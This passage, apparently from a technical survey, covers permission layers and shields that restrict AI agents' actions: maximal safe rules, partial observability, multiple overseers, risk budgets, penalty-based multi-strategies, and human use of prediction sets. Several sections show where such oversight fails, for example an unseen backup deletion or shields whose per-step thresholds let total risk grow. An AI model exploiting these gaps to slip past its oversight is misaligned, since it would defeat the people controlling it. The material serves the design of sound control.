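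For the reading agent, a single co-live constraint on reading covers every Rₙ. This is consistent with Bernet and colleagues' result, because the constraint is a template and not a permitted-set rule. It specifies which policies are acceptable but never identifies a read that the layer should refuse. Somebody still has to choose an acceptable policy and make sure the agent follows it.

In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single winning strategy with the corresponding standard algorithm. Designers can combine the templates for several requirements by joining their lists of constraints, unless the constraints conflict. A conflict arises, for example, when one template allows a move only finitely often and another requires the agent to make it infinitely often. The algorithm then adds the requirement that the agent eventually stop visiting the vertex where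 the conflict arises, and the computation starts again. This method can miss solutions in principle, but the researchers' tool found every winning vertex in all 1,400 of their benchmark games.

Templates of this kind also exclude some good strategies. Suppose an agent has to keep delivering reports. It can deliver each one directly or give it to a colleague, who either delivers it or hands it back. The template requires infinitely many direct deliveries. The agent could instead rely on the colleague and deliver directly only after the colleague hands a report back. This always works, but if the colleague never hands one back, the agent makes no direct deliveries and violates the template. More complex templates from earlier work capture every winning strategy, but they take longer to compute and lose many solutions when designers combine them.

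The simplest way to obtain a policy from a template is to delete all unsafe and co-live moves and alternate among the rest. For the reading agent, this again rules out all reading. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with chance events, in which the controller must win with probability 1. It also proposes a less restrictive way to extract a policy. The policy chooses moves at random, and each time it uses a co-live move, that move's weight is multiplied by a factor below 1.

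With a factor of one half, the reading agent reads a first file with probability 1/2. If it does, it reads a second with probability 1/3, and if it reads the second, it reads a third with probability 1/5. Any finite number of reads is possible, but endless reading has probability zero. This guarantee is weaker than one that covers every permitted run. It also requires the layer to make the random choices, since an agent that chooses for itself could read every time.

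### Requiring only that the agent can still finish

In supervisory control, a largest rule exists even for tasks that have to finish. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt explain why in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*. They treat supervision as a game in which the supervisor permits a set of events and the plant picks one of them. In an ordinary game of this kind, the supervisor would have to make sure that the plant finishes, whatever it picks. The nonblocking requirement is only that the plant can still finish after every permitted sequence of events. The researchers call this a cooperative game and prove that it has a largest winning strategy, which they find surprising because the ordinary game does not have one.

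For the reading agent, the rule that always permits both reading and answering is nonblocking, because the agent can answer after any number of reads. It is the largest nonblocking rule, and it permits everything that any Rₙ permits. It also permits endless reading, which no longer counts as a violation.

The weaker requirement makes sense if the plant will eventually finish when nothing prevents it. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, observe that standard supervisors can enforce safety properties while preserving the plant's existing liveness properties. They note that a maximally permissive solution does not exist in general for requirements on infinite runs, and they settle for finding some solution. A machine that completes every job it starts has the necessary liveness. Whether a language-model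 agent has it is an empirical question, and a designer who can't answer it should set a deadline.

### When the layer cannot see every event

Even a pure safety property may have no largest rule if the layer cannot observe some events. Suppose an agent can delete both a file and its backup, and at least one copy must survive. If the layer can observe both deletions, the largest rule permits either one and then blocks the other.

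Now suppose the layer detects when the agent deletes the file but not when it deletes the backup. The layer can still block the backup's deletion by withholding the agent's password for the backup service. If the layer permits both deletions at the start, the agent could delete the backup and then the file. The layer has no basis for blocking the second deletion because it has not detected the first.

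The layer therefore has to forbid one of the deletions altogether. One safe rule lets the agent delete the file but not the backup, and another lets it delete the backup but not the file. Both rules are maximal, because adding anything to either would make it unsafe, so there is no largest safe rule. The previous section's method of merging rules doesn't help, because it applies each rule only in states that the rule can reach, and this layer cannot observe whether the backup still exists. A shared limit on risk can cause a similar conflict even if the layer can observe everything.

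To state the general condition, let O(w) be what the layer sees of a string of events w, which is w without the hidden events. As before, L contains all strings that the plant can generate, K contains the acceptable ones, and K̄ contains their prefixes. K is observable if, for all strings w and v in K̄ with O(w) = O(v) and every controllable event σ,

if wσ ∈ K̄ and vσ ∈ L, then vσ ∈ K̄.

Observability requires that if two histories look the same to the layer, an event acceptable after one must also be acceptable after the other, unless it cannot happen there. Schmidt's *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* states that a nonblocking supervisor whose completed strings are exactly those in K exists if and only if K is observable and meets the two conditions for a layer that sees everything.

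Let f stand for deleting the file, b for deleting the backup and ε for the empty string, in which nothing has happened yet. The language {ε, f, b} permits either deletion but not both. It isn't observable, because the layer cannot tell ε from b, and f is acceptable after ε but not after b. The languages {ε, f} and {ε, b} are both observable, but their union, {ε, f, b}, is not. The language {ε, f} passes the test only because it does not contain b, so the test does not require comparing b with ε. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* calls the test "myopic" for this reason.

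The intersection of two observable sets is also observable, as Schmidt notes. Two teams can therefore combine their rules by permitting only what both permit. In this example, the combined rule permits neither deletion.

### Restoring a largest rule

Control theorists often replace observability with a stronger condition called normality. For a language K that contains all its own prefixes, the condition is

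K = {w ∈ L : O(w) = O(v) for some v ∈ K}.

Normality requires that any possible string that looks like an acceptable one also be acceptable. Unions preserve normality, because a string that looks like a member of the union looks like a member of one of the original languages, which must then contain it. So there is always a largest normal language. According to Schmidt, one can compute it by removing from K every string that looks like a forbidden one, together with all its continuations. This can take exponential time.

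In the deletion example, the forbidden strings are fb and bf. The layer sees only f in both cases, so the procedure removes f and leaves {ε, b}. The resulting rule protects the file and lets the agent delete the backup, regardless of which copy is more valuable. This is because normality never allows the layer to block an event it cannot see, as *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* points out.

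The restriction can rule out obvious solutions. Suppose the company forbids the agent from deleting the backup. The string b is now forbidden, and it looks the same as ε, so the procedure removes ε and everything that follows it. Nothing remains, even though the layer could meet the requirement by withholding the password.

The same paper proposes relative observability, a condition between observability and normality. It compares look-alike strings within a larger language that is the same for every candidate rule, so unions preserve the condition and a largest solution exists. The larger language can be K itself, or the largest behaviour that a layer with full sight would permit. If the company forbids deleting the backup, this method gives the obvious rule of permitting f and blocking b. If the requirement is only that one copy must survive, it again protects the file and gives up the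 backup. A company that would rather keep the backup has to write that into the requirement.

There is no need to choose between these conditions if the layer sees every event it can block. Observability and normality then coincide (Komenda, Lin and van Schuppen, 2019), so a largest rule exists. A layer that every tool call must pass through meets this requirement, at least for the calls themselves. The backup case is different because the layer withholds a password that the agent would use elsewhere. If the backup service reported every deletion to the layer at once, the layer could permit either deletion again.

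### Several overseers

Large systems may have several overseers, each responsible for different tools. Suppose one overseer sees and can block only file deletions, and another sees and can block only backup deletions. Each sees every event it can block, which would guarantee a largest rule if there were only one overseer. With two, the conflict returns because the file overseer can't see whether the agent has deleted the backup. If the backup is gone, it should block the file's deletion, but it has to decide as it did at the start.

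If both overseers permit deletions, the agent can destroy both copies, and if both refuse, it can't delete anything. They therefore have to agree beforehand which one will always refuse.

Coobservability extends observability to several overseers. Suppose an event can happen only if every overseer able to block it permits it. Then, whenever the requirement rules out an event that could happen next, at least one overseer able to block it must know enough to do so, meaning that the event is unacceptable after every permitted history that looks the same to that overseer. Observability is the case with one overseer, so unions do not preserve coobservability either. For systems made of many modules, researchers again use normality to get a largest solution, as in *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), but Komenda and colleagues warn that the largest normal language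 is particularly difficult to compute for such systems.

Coobservability depends on who can block an event as well as who can see it. In the deletion example, the company could let each overseer block both deletions without showing either overseer anything new. The backup overseer would then block the file's deletion as soon as it saw the agent delete the backup, and the file overseer would do the reverse. Together they would permit either deletion but never both, as a single layer that sees everything would. This works only if each block takes effect before the agent's next action.

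## Permitted sets under a limit on risk or cost

Consider an agent that moves a company's database to a new server in two steps. Before each step it can make a backup, which is slow but safe, or skip the backup, which carries a 6% risk of losing data. The company accepts a total risk of at most 10%. The agent can skip either backup and stay within the limit. If it skips both, the probability that it loses data at some point is

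1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164, or 11.6%.

A rule that depends only on the current step can therefore permit skipping at one of the two steps, but not at both. A rule with memory can let the agent skip the first backup, and let it skip the second only if it made the first. This rule permits everything that either of the simpler rules permits, and the total risk never exceeds 6%.

If the cost of each action is known in advance, as with money or tokens, the layer only needs to store a running total. A cap on the total is a safety property, so a largest rule exists. A limit on a probability or an average is harder to enforce because it depends on every way a run could have gone, and the layer observes only one.

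### When memory is not enough

Suppose that an agent receives one job per run, which is equally likely to be of kind A or kind B. Each kind has a shortcut that causes harm with a probability of 16%, and the limit is again 10%. An agent that takes the shortcut for only one kind of job has a total risk of 8%, while an agent that takes it for both has a risk of 16%. Memory does not help here, because when an A job arrives, the layer cannot observe what the agent would have done with a B job. If the layer permits both shortcuts, some agents will exceed the limit, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

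Heck and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They call a shield safe if every agent behind it meets the limit, and permissive if it never changes the choices of an agent that already meets the limit. If the limit is zero, a shield can be both, as in the safety games of the previous section. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they give a model with five states and no loops in which no shield is both. Merging safe rules fails for the same reason, since it is safe to permit the shortcut for A jobs alone or B jobs alone, but not for both.

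A designer can restore a largest rule by tightening the requirement, much as adding a deadline does for an agent that must eventually answer. The layer adds up the probabilities of harm of the risky actions in each run, and it blocks any action that would take the run's total above 10 percentage points. The overall probability of harm is at most the average total per run, so it stays within 10%. The cap on each run's total is a safety property and has a largest rule. But this rule blocks the 16-point shortcut for both kinds of job, although permitting it for one of them would be safe.

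### Multi-strategies and penalties

Without a largest safe rule, the designer needs another way to choose the best safe rule. Dräger and colleagues assign each action a penalty, which a rule incurs if it blocks that action. They then look for the sound rule with the lowest total penalty. A rule is sound if every policy that complies with it meets the requirement. The penalty for blocking an action reflects how much it matters that the agent keeps that option. If the second backup of the database takes much longer than the first, the designer can set a higher penalty for preventing the agent from skipping it. The best rule without memory then lets the agent skip the second backup but not the first.

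Their model is a game in which a controller and its environment make choices and chance decides some of the outcomes. A multi-strategy θ gives a nonempty set θ(s) of permitted actions for each controller state s. The requirement limits either the probability of reaching certain states or the expected total of some cost or reward. If ψ(s, a) is the penalty for blocking action a in state s, the static penalty of θ is

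Σₛ Σ ψ(s, a), where the inner sum covers the available actions a that are not in θ(s).

The dynamic penalty is instead the expected sum of the penalties that the rule incurs during a run, under the worst combination of environment and complying policy. Blocking an action in a state that the agent almost never reaches counts in full towards the static penalty but hardly at all towards the dynamic one.

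In the robot example from the first section, where the limit is five moves on average, the sound rule lets the robot start by going south or east. After the robot goes south, it could go east or back north, and the rule blocks north. If every blocked move has a penalty of 1, the static penalty of this rule is 1, the lowest possible for a rule with fixed sets. If the limit were 16 moves, the rule could also permit north, and its penalty would be 0.

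The layer may also draw the permitted set at random, and Dräger and colleagues prove that this can lower the penalty further. In a case modelled on their proof, an agent can send a document for review or skip the review, and each document must have at least a 50% chance of going to review. A rule with fixed sets has to block skipping every time, but a rule that blocks it with a probability of one half, as in a spot check, also meets the requirement and has half the penalty.

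With random sets, however, there may be no best rule under the static penalty. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which can keep reading files or answer, must answer with probability 1. The layer can ensure this by withdrawing the option to read with a small positive probability ε at each step, for a penalty of only ε. A smaller ε always gives a lower penalty, but at ε = 0 the agent may read forever.

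### The cost of finding and checking a set

Under a shared limit, whether the layer can permit one action depends on which others it permits, so it can no longer assess each action only by where it leads. Dräger and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a sound rule exists with a penalty below a given bound, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether a set of items can have a high enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing which risky actions to permit is similar, because each one uses up part of the limit but avoids a penalty.

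For fixed sets, the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For random sets, Dräger and colleagues show only that the problem can be solved with polynomial memory, which may still take exponential time. They expect this bound to be hard to improve, because a better one would also advance a long-standing open problem about sums of square roots.

Checking a given rule is easier than finding the best one, but it still takes more computation than checking a prescription. When a prescription fixes every action and only chance decides the rest, the checker can calculate the risk by solving a system of linear equations. With permitted sets, the checker has to solve an optimisation problem to find the worst choice the agent could make in every state, as if the agent were an adversary. Both calculations take polynomial time if the sets depend only on the state,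 so the more serious drawback is that the guarantee is only as good as the worst complying policy. In the robot example, permitting both directions guarantees an average of five moves, while prescribing the southern route guarantees 3.5.

To find the best fixed sets, Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the rule permits action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s) stands for the expected reward from s in the worst case. If the requirement is an expected reward of at least b from the initial state s₀, the solver minimises the static penalty subject to three main constraints:

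- x(s₀) ≥ b
- Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ 1
- x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σₜ p(t | s, a) · x(t) + (1 − y(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and p(t | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state t. The last constraint ensures that x(s) is no higher than the expected reward from any permitted action. If the rule blocks the action, the term 1 − y(s, a) equals 1, and the constraint has no effect because the researchers scale all rewards to keep the totals below 1. In the environment's states, every action counts as permitted. Limits on cost work the same way with the signs reversed. The solver finds better rules as it runs, so a designer who stops it early can still have a sound rule, though it may block more than necessary.

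The table shows some of the case studies by Dräger and colleagues, with the times for the faster of their two solvers.

| Case | States | Requirement | Lowest penalty | Time to find one policy | Time to find the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 | at least 99.9% chance of using preferred machines | 0.01 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Sharing a local energy grid | 62,245 | at most 10% chance that a user breaks the protocol | 52 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
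| Sharing a local energy grid | 62,245 | at most 1% chance that a user breaks the protocol | 186 | 0.04 s | 12.27 s |
| Investing in a hostile market | 21,593 | at least 90% of the maximum expected profit | 1 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming teams | 96,666 | at least 99.99% chance of completing a task | 0.890 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

Penalties cannot be compared between cases because each case has its own weights. Within the energy case, lowering the limit from 10% to 1% raises the penalty from 52 to 186. A single restriction is enough for the investor, who can act freely after buying shares immediately and still reach the profit target. Solving times depend strongly on the number of actions and on the solver, and the slower solver needed about three minutes for the last case. Random sets are even harder to compute. They lowered the penalty from 1.01 to about 0.90 in a model with 49 states, but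 on most of the larger models the solver reached its five-minute limit before confirming that it had found the best rule.

### Measures of permissiveness

The previous sections compared rules by inclusion, or whether one permits everything the other does. This needs no weights, but it cannot rank a rule that lets the agent skip only the first backup against one that lets it skip only the second. Penalties can rank any two rules, but the ranking depends on the weights and on how the penalties add up.

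Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, define the penalty of an infinite run as the average weight per step of the moves that the rule blocks. They prove that a rule with the lowest average penalty always exists, even for liveness requirements that have no largest rule by inclusion. In one of their examples, the controller can stay where it is or move to a vertex that it must visit infinitely often. The best rule blocks staying only at longer and longer intervals, so the average penalty is 0. No rule with finite memory can achieve this, because the intervals have to keep growing.

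Their method turns every permitted set into a single move. If the controller has k moves at some vertex, it has 2ᵏ − 1 moves there in the new game, one for each nonempty set. Choosing a set carries a penalty equal to the weight of the moves it leaves out, and the opponent then picks a move from the set. The best ordinary strategy in the new game corresponds to the best permitted-set rule in the original one. Although the new game can be exponentially larger, Bouyer and colleagues prove that deciding whether some rule stays below a given penalty is in both NP and coNP, so either answer, yes or no, has a short proof.

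Averaging the penalty makes sense for an agent that runs indefinitely, but not for a task that ends. Suppose one rule lets the agent read 100 files before it must answer, and another lets it read none. Both have an average penalty of 0, because neither blocks anything after the answer. Adding up the penalties along a run doesn't distinguish the rules either, because each blocks reading at most once. Comparing the permitted sets by inclusion does distinguish them, because the first rule permits everything the second permits and more.

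Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, add up penalties along a run and weigh them against the cost of reaching a target. In their example, the lowest cost that a rule can guarantee is 6, and any rule that guarantees this cost has a penalty of at least 12. Another rule has a penalty of only 2 but permits a detour that can raise the cost to 16. Deciding whether some rule keeps both numbers below given bounds is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the designer gives one number strict priority over the other, the problem is in NP.

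The problem is difficult partly because the best rule may depend on the cost so far. Dräger and colleagues consider only rules without memory, which choose using only the current state. For the database agent, they would find the better rule only if the modeller included in the state whether the agent had made the first backup.

### Shields that compare each action with the safest one

A layer can avoid searching through sets of actions if it judges each action separately. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate, for each action a in state s, the probability v(s, a) of a safety violation if the agent takes a and then always makes the safest choices. With a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits a if

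δ · v(s, a) ≤ v*(s),

where v*(s) is the lowest such probability for any action in s. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, it permits any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action is always available, and the agent can still achieve the lowest possible risk.

The threshold does not limit risk over a long run, because each calculation assumes that the agent will take the safest action at every later step. Suppose the safest action always has a 0.1% risk of harm, a faster action has a 1% risk, and the shield calculates risk over ten steps. The risk is about 1.0% if the agent always takes the safest action, and about 1.9% if it takes the faster action once and then the safest action nine times. At δ = 0.5 the shield permits the faster action, and it does so again at every later step because the calculation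 is the same. Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the faster action has a 63% probability of causing harm, compared with 9.5% for one that always takes the safest action.

Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They consider a stricter shield that assumes the worst choices will follow each action and permits only actions whose risk then stays below a fixed threshold. This would guarantee a limit on risk, but it might leave the agent with very few permitted actions, or none. Heck and colleagues show that for any δ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the δ-shield lets an agent continue even after its choices have made it impossible to stay within the limit.

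The same threshold can also be too strict. If some action carries no risk, v*(s) is zero, and the shield permits only actions without risk. The database agent could then never skip a backup, even though the company accepts a risk of 10%. Heck and colleagues also test a version that permits an action if its risk exceeds v*(s) by no more than a fixed allowance. But an allowance of six percentage points would let the agent skip both backups, and the total risk would again be 11.6%.

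Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They limited the shield to the next ten steps and left the dots out of its model, which cut the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts, the shield raised the share of wins only from 1% to 7%. With four, the agent never won, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. Computing the shield took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest.

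These results show that a local threshold can prevent many immediate accidents, but not that it keeps the total risk of a long task below a chosen limit. Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the threshold whenever the agent stops making progress, which would weaken any such limit further.

### Shields that track the total risk

To enforce a limit on the whole run, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk of a run as

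Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)).

In this formula, Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the run reaches step k in the way it did, given the agent's choices. V(sₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from the state at that step. Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the probability of harm if the agent chooses dₖ at that step and makes the safest choices afterwards. Each term measures how much the agent's choice at one step adds to the total risk.

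An optimistic shield permits choices until the risk incurred exceeds what remains under the limit. In the example with two kinds of job, the shortcut for an A job adds 0.5 × 16% = 8% to the total risk, so the shield permits it. It permits the shortcut for a B job for the same reason, and an agent that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 16%. The optimistic shield permits every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones.

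A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choices in every situation that did not arise. If the agent always takes the shortcut for A jobs, the shield blocks the shortcut because it assumes the agent would also take it for B jobs. This keeps every agent within the limit but blocks some safe policies. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields permitted no more than shields that allow only the safest actions, while optimistic ones blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

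Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. For the two kinds of job, one saturated shield lets the agent take the shortcut for every A job and for B jobs with probability up to 25%. Another allows it with probability up to 62.5% for each kind. Both use the full 10%, and neither permits everything the other does. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the designer still has to choose which one to use. Using these shields also requires the probabilities with which the agent chooses, which a layer that receives only finished tool calls does not have.

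Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one at a time, adding each if the enlarged shield is still safe. The result depends on the order, because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one. Building a permissive shield may also require a very large log.

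The layer can add choices while the agent is in service, but only between runs. Suppose it updates the shield during a run. An A job arrives, the agent proposes the shortcut, and the layer permits it because the shield does not yet allow any risk for B jobs. If a B job had arrived instead, the layer would have permitted that shortcut because the shield did not yet allow any risk for A jobs. The total risk is again 16%, even though the shield was safe after every update.

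Another solution is for the agent to commit itself before the next situation is known. It starts with a risk budget of 10% and declares how much to reserve for each situation that may come next. The layer checks that the average of these amounts, weighted by the situations' probabilities, does not exceed the current budget, and then holds the agent to the amount for the situation that arises. An agent that wants the shortcut for A jobs reserves 16% for A and nothing for B, an average of 8%. If it reserves 16% for both, the average exceeds the budget and the layer rejects the declaration. After skipping the first backup without losing data, the database agent has only about 4.3% left, so it has to make the second. Every safe policy is permitted under some declaration, because the agent can declare the policy's own risk in each situation. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which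 covers only layers that rely solely on the history and the current choice.

Recent work in reinforcement learning also aims to limit the total risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks the policy with the highest reward among those that reach an unsafe state with probability at most p, with guarantees of both safety and optimality. It assumes that the probabilities in the model are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops this assumption and learns a robust model, which gives ranges for the probabilities instead of exact values. Under some assumptions, its shield permits exactly those policies that are safe in the learned model. For a limit strictly between 0 and 1, a shield can do this only if it uses more than the history and the current choice, or if the assumptions exclude the cases in the impossibility proof.

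The guarantee in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends to the real system with high confidence, both during and after learning. With little data the ranges are wide, and the shield must block any policy that would be unsafe for even one value within them. As the agent gathers data, the ranges narrow and the shield can permit more.

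## What a wider set costs in task performance

Suppose a customer-service agent can settle a complaint with a refund or a replacement, and both are safe. The remedy the customer wants is worth 10 points, and the other is worth 4. The oversight layer has access to the order but not the customer's message, and its only information about preferences is that 60% of customers want a refund. If it prescribes a refund every time, the average score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

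If the layer permits both remedies, the result depends on how well the agent reads the message. An agent that picks the right remedy 90% of the time averages 9.4, and one that is right half the time averages 7. Permitting both is better than prescribing one if the agent is right more than 60% of the time, because the prescribed remedy is right for 60% of customers.

A wider set can contain the best action, which a narrower set might exclude, but it also lets an agent that chooses poorly do worse on the task.

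### The worst-case value of a rule

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, measure how badly a complying agent could do by assuming that it always makes the worst permitted choice. As before, r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and p(t | s, a) the probability of reaching state t. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its size. The worst-case value V_P of a permitted-set rule P is then

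V_P(s) = min Q_P(s, a) over all a in P(s), where

Q_P(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₜ p(t | s, a) · V_P(t).

Any standard algorithm for finding the best policy can compute this value. The designer reverses the sign of every reward and restricts the algorithm to actions in the permitted sets. The best policy for the reversed rewards is then the worst one for the original rewards.

Let V* be the value of the best policy without any restrictions, and B_P the value of the best policy that complies with P. The gap between the optimum and the worst case has two parts:

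V* − V_P = (V* − B_P) + (B_P − V_P).

The first part is the loss from excluding good actions, and the second is what a poor chooser can lose within the sets. Widening the sets never increases the first part or reduces the second.

The worst-case calculation covers only choices that depend on what the layer records. In the customer-service example, replacements average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, so the worst-case value of permitting both remedies appears to be 6.4. But an agent that reads the messages has information the layer doesn't record. A good agent can use it to do better than the prescription, while an agent that always misunderstands the messages averages 4, which is below the calculated minimum.

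### How small losses add up

A simple way to build a set is to permit every action that is almost as good as the best one. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and let V*(s) be the value of the best action in s. The layer could permit a whenever Q*(s, a) is at most 0.5 below V*(s).

For example, an agent may answer an endless series of support tickets, with a discount factor of 0.9. A careful answer earns 1 point and a standard template earns 0.5. Always answering carefully is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Using the template once and then answering carefully is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 points. The loss is 0.5 points, or 5%, so the layer permits the template.

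It also permits the template for every later ticket, for the same reason. An agent that always uses the template earns 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the total loss is 5, half the optimum. In general, a permitted loss of c at every step can add up to c/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 0.5 per step could add up to 50.

Some shields in the previous section make the same error by assuming that the agent will take the safest action at every later step. To keep the total loss within 0.5, the layer could permit a loss of only 0.05 per ticket, or it could count uses of the template and permit it for a single ticket.

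### The widest rule within a tolerance

Milani Fard and Pineau call a rule ε-optimal if V_P(s) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s) in every state, a definition that requires V* to be nonnegative. They look for the ε-optimal rule that permits the most actions in total across all states.

Their search starts from a conservative rule, which permits action a if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σₜ p(t | s, a) · V*(t) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s).

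This condition assumes that the agent's later choices will use up the whole tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the left side for the ticket agent's template is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05, which is below the required 9.5, so the rule excludes the template. It would permit any kind of answer that earned at least 0.95.

The conservative rule often leaves some of the tolerance unused, so the search adds actions one at a time and recalculates the worst-case value after each addition. If a rule exceeds the tolerance, every wider rule does too, so the search can skip those. As with the two backups in the previous section, there may be several rules that can't be widened any further, so the search has to compare them.

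Milani Fard and Pineau also give an integer program similar to that of Dräger and colleagues, except that it maximises the number of permitted actions. Both methods can take exponential time, but the search could handle problems with a few hundred state-action pairs.

One such problem came from a clinical trial that compared sequences of treatments for depression in more than 4,000 patients. The model had four levels of severity, up to four treatment steps and 19 treatments, with a reward for remission. With no tolerance, the rule for the second step permitted one treatment for each level of severity. With a tolerance of 1%, it permitted five treatments in total across the four levels, and with 2%, eleven. The search time rose from 1.4 seconds to about two minutes. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that doctors could use the results for several tolerances side by side, and choose a smaller tolerance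 when they want to rely more on the system.

### Learning the sets from hospital records

The search needs a model of the task, but hospitals usually have only records of past treatments. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore learn the sets directly from data. They aim for a rule that satisfies

P(s) = {a : Q_P(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s)}.

The definition is circular because Q_P depends on the sets in later states, and it may have no solution, as in the ticket agent example. If the set excludes the template, using the template once is worth 9.5, so it belongs in the set. If the set includes the template, the template's worst-case value drops to 5, so it doesn't belong.

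Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one solution exists if the task never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative. One can then work out the sets backwards from the end of the task. A task with a fixed deadline never returns to an earlier state if the state includes the step number.

Their learning method modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves its estimates of Q after each observed step. Suppose that action a in state s earned reward r and led to state t. The update is

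Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · min Q(t, b) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a small step size and the minimum covers all actions b with Q(t, b) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(t). Ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum over all actions instead, and the modified version falls back on it when no action passes the test. The algorithm needs V* as an input, which a separate run of ordinary Q-learning can estimate.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital. With a tolerance of 5%, half the states had more than one permitted action.

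The best single-action policy had an estimated value of about 92, compared with 73 for the treatments doctors had given. For the sets, one estimation method gave 84.3 and another 89.7, which are 8% and 3% below the same methods' estimates for the single-action policy. These figures are for a policy that spreads almost all its choices over the permitted actions, so they don't measure the worst case. They also come from past records, and no clinician chose from the sets.

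Some of the sets look medically odd because, in some states, very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. Alternatively, a state may group together patients who need opposite treatments, as the customer-service layer does with its customers. A clinician who could tell the patients apart might then gain a lot from the set or, by choosing badly, lose far more than 5%.

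### People with a shortlist and people on their own

Milani Fard and Pineau used a web game to test how people use narrowed sets. Players clicked on words in Wikipedia pages to reach as many pages as possible that contained a target word. Some players saw hints, which were words highlighted by a rule with a tolerance of 10%, but they could click on any word. For the target "marriage", players with hints reached 2.63 pages on average, compared with 1.94 for players without hints and 1.88 for the computer alone. Results for "military" and "book" were similar. For "animal", where the computer did much worse than people, the hints made no significant difference. Each group had between 67 and 123 players. The experiment used seven target words, but only these four had enough data.

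In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examined whether people should be free to ignore the set. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about what was in blurred or distorted pictures, with 16 possible answers. An image classifier produced the sets of suggested answers by conformal prediction, which adjusts them so that they contain the right answer with a chosen probability. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier's first choice was right 84.8% of the time.

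In the strict version, participants had to choose from the shortlist, while the lenient version also let them choose "other" and give a different answer. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive setting. In the lenient version, participants sometimes corrected a shortlist that lacked the right answer, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the shortlist contained the right one, because they were not good enough at recognising when to overrule the classifier.

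*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomised trial with 450 people that even an optional shortlist can help. Participants received no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. The effect sizes in the table are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants.

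| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average size of the conformal set | Effect of the conformal set compared with no help | Effect compared with three fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Classifying emotions in comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

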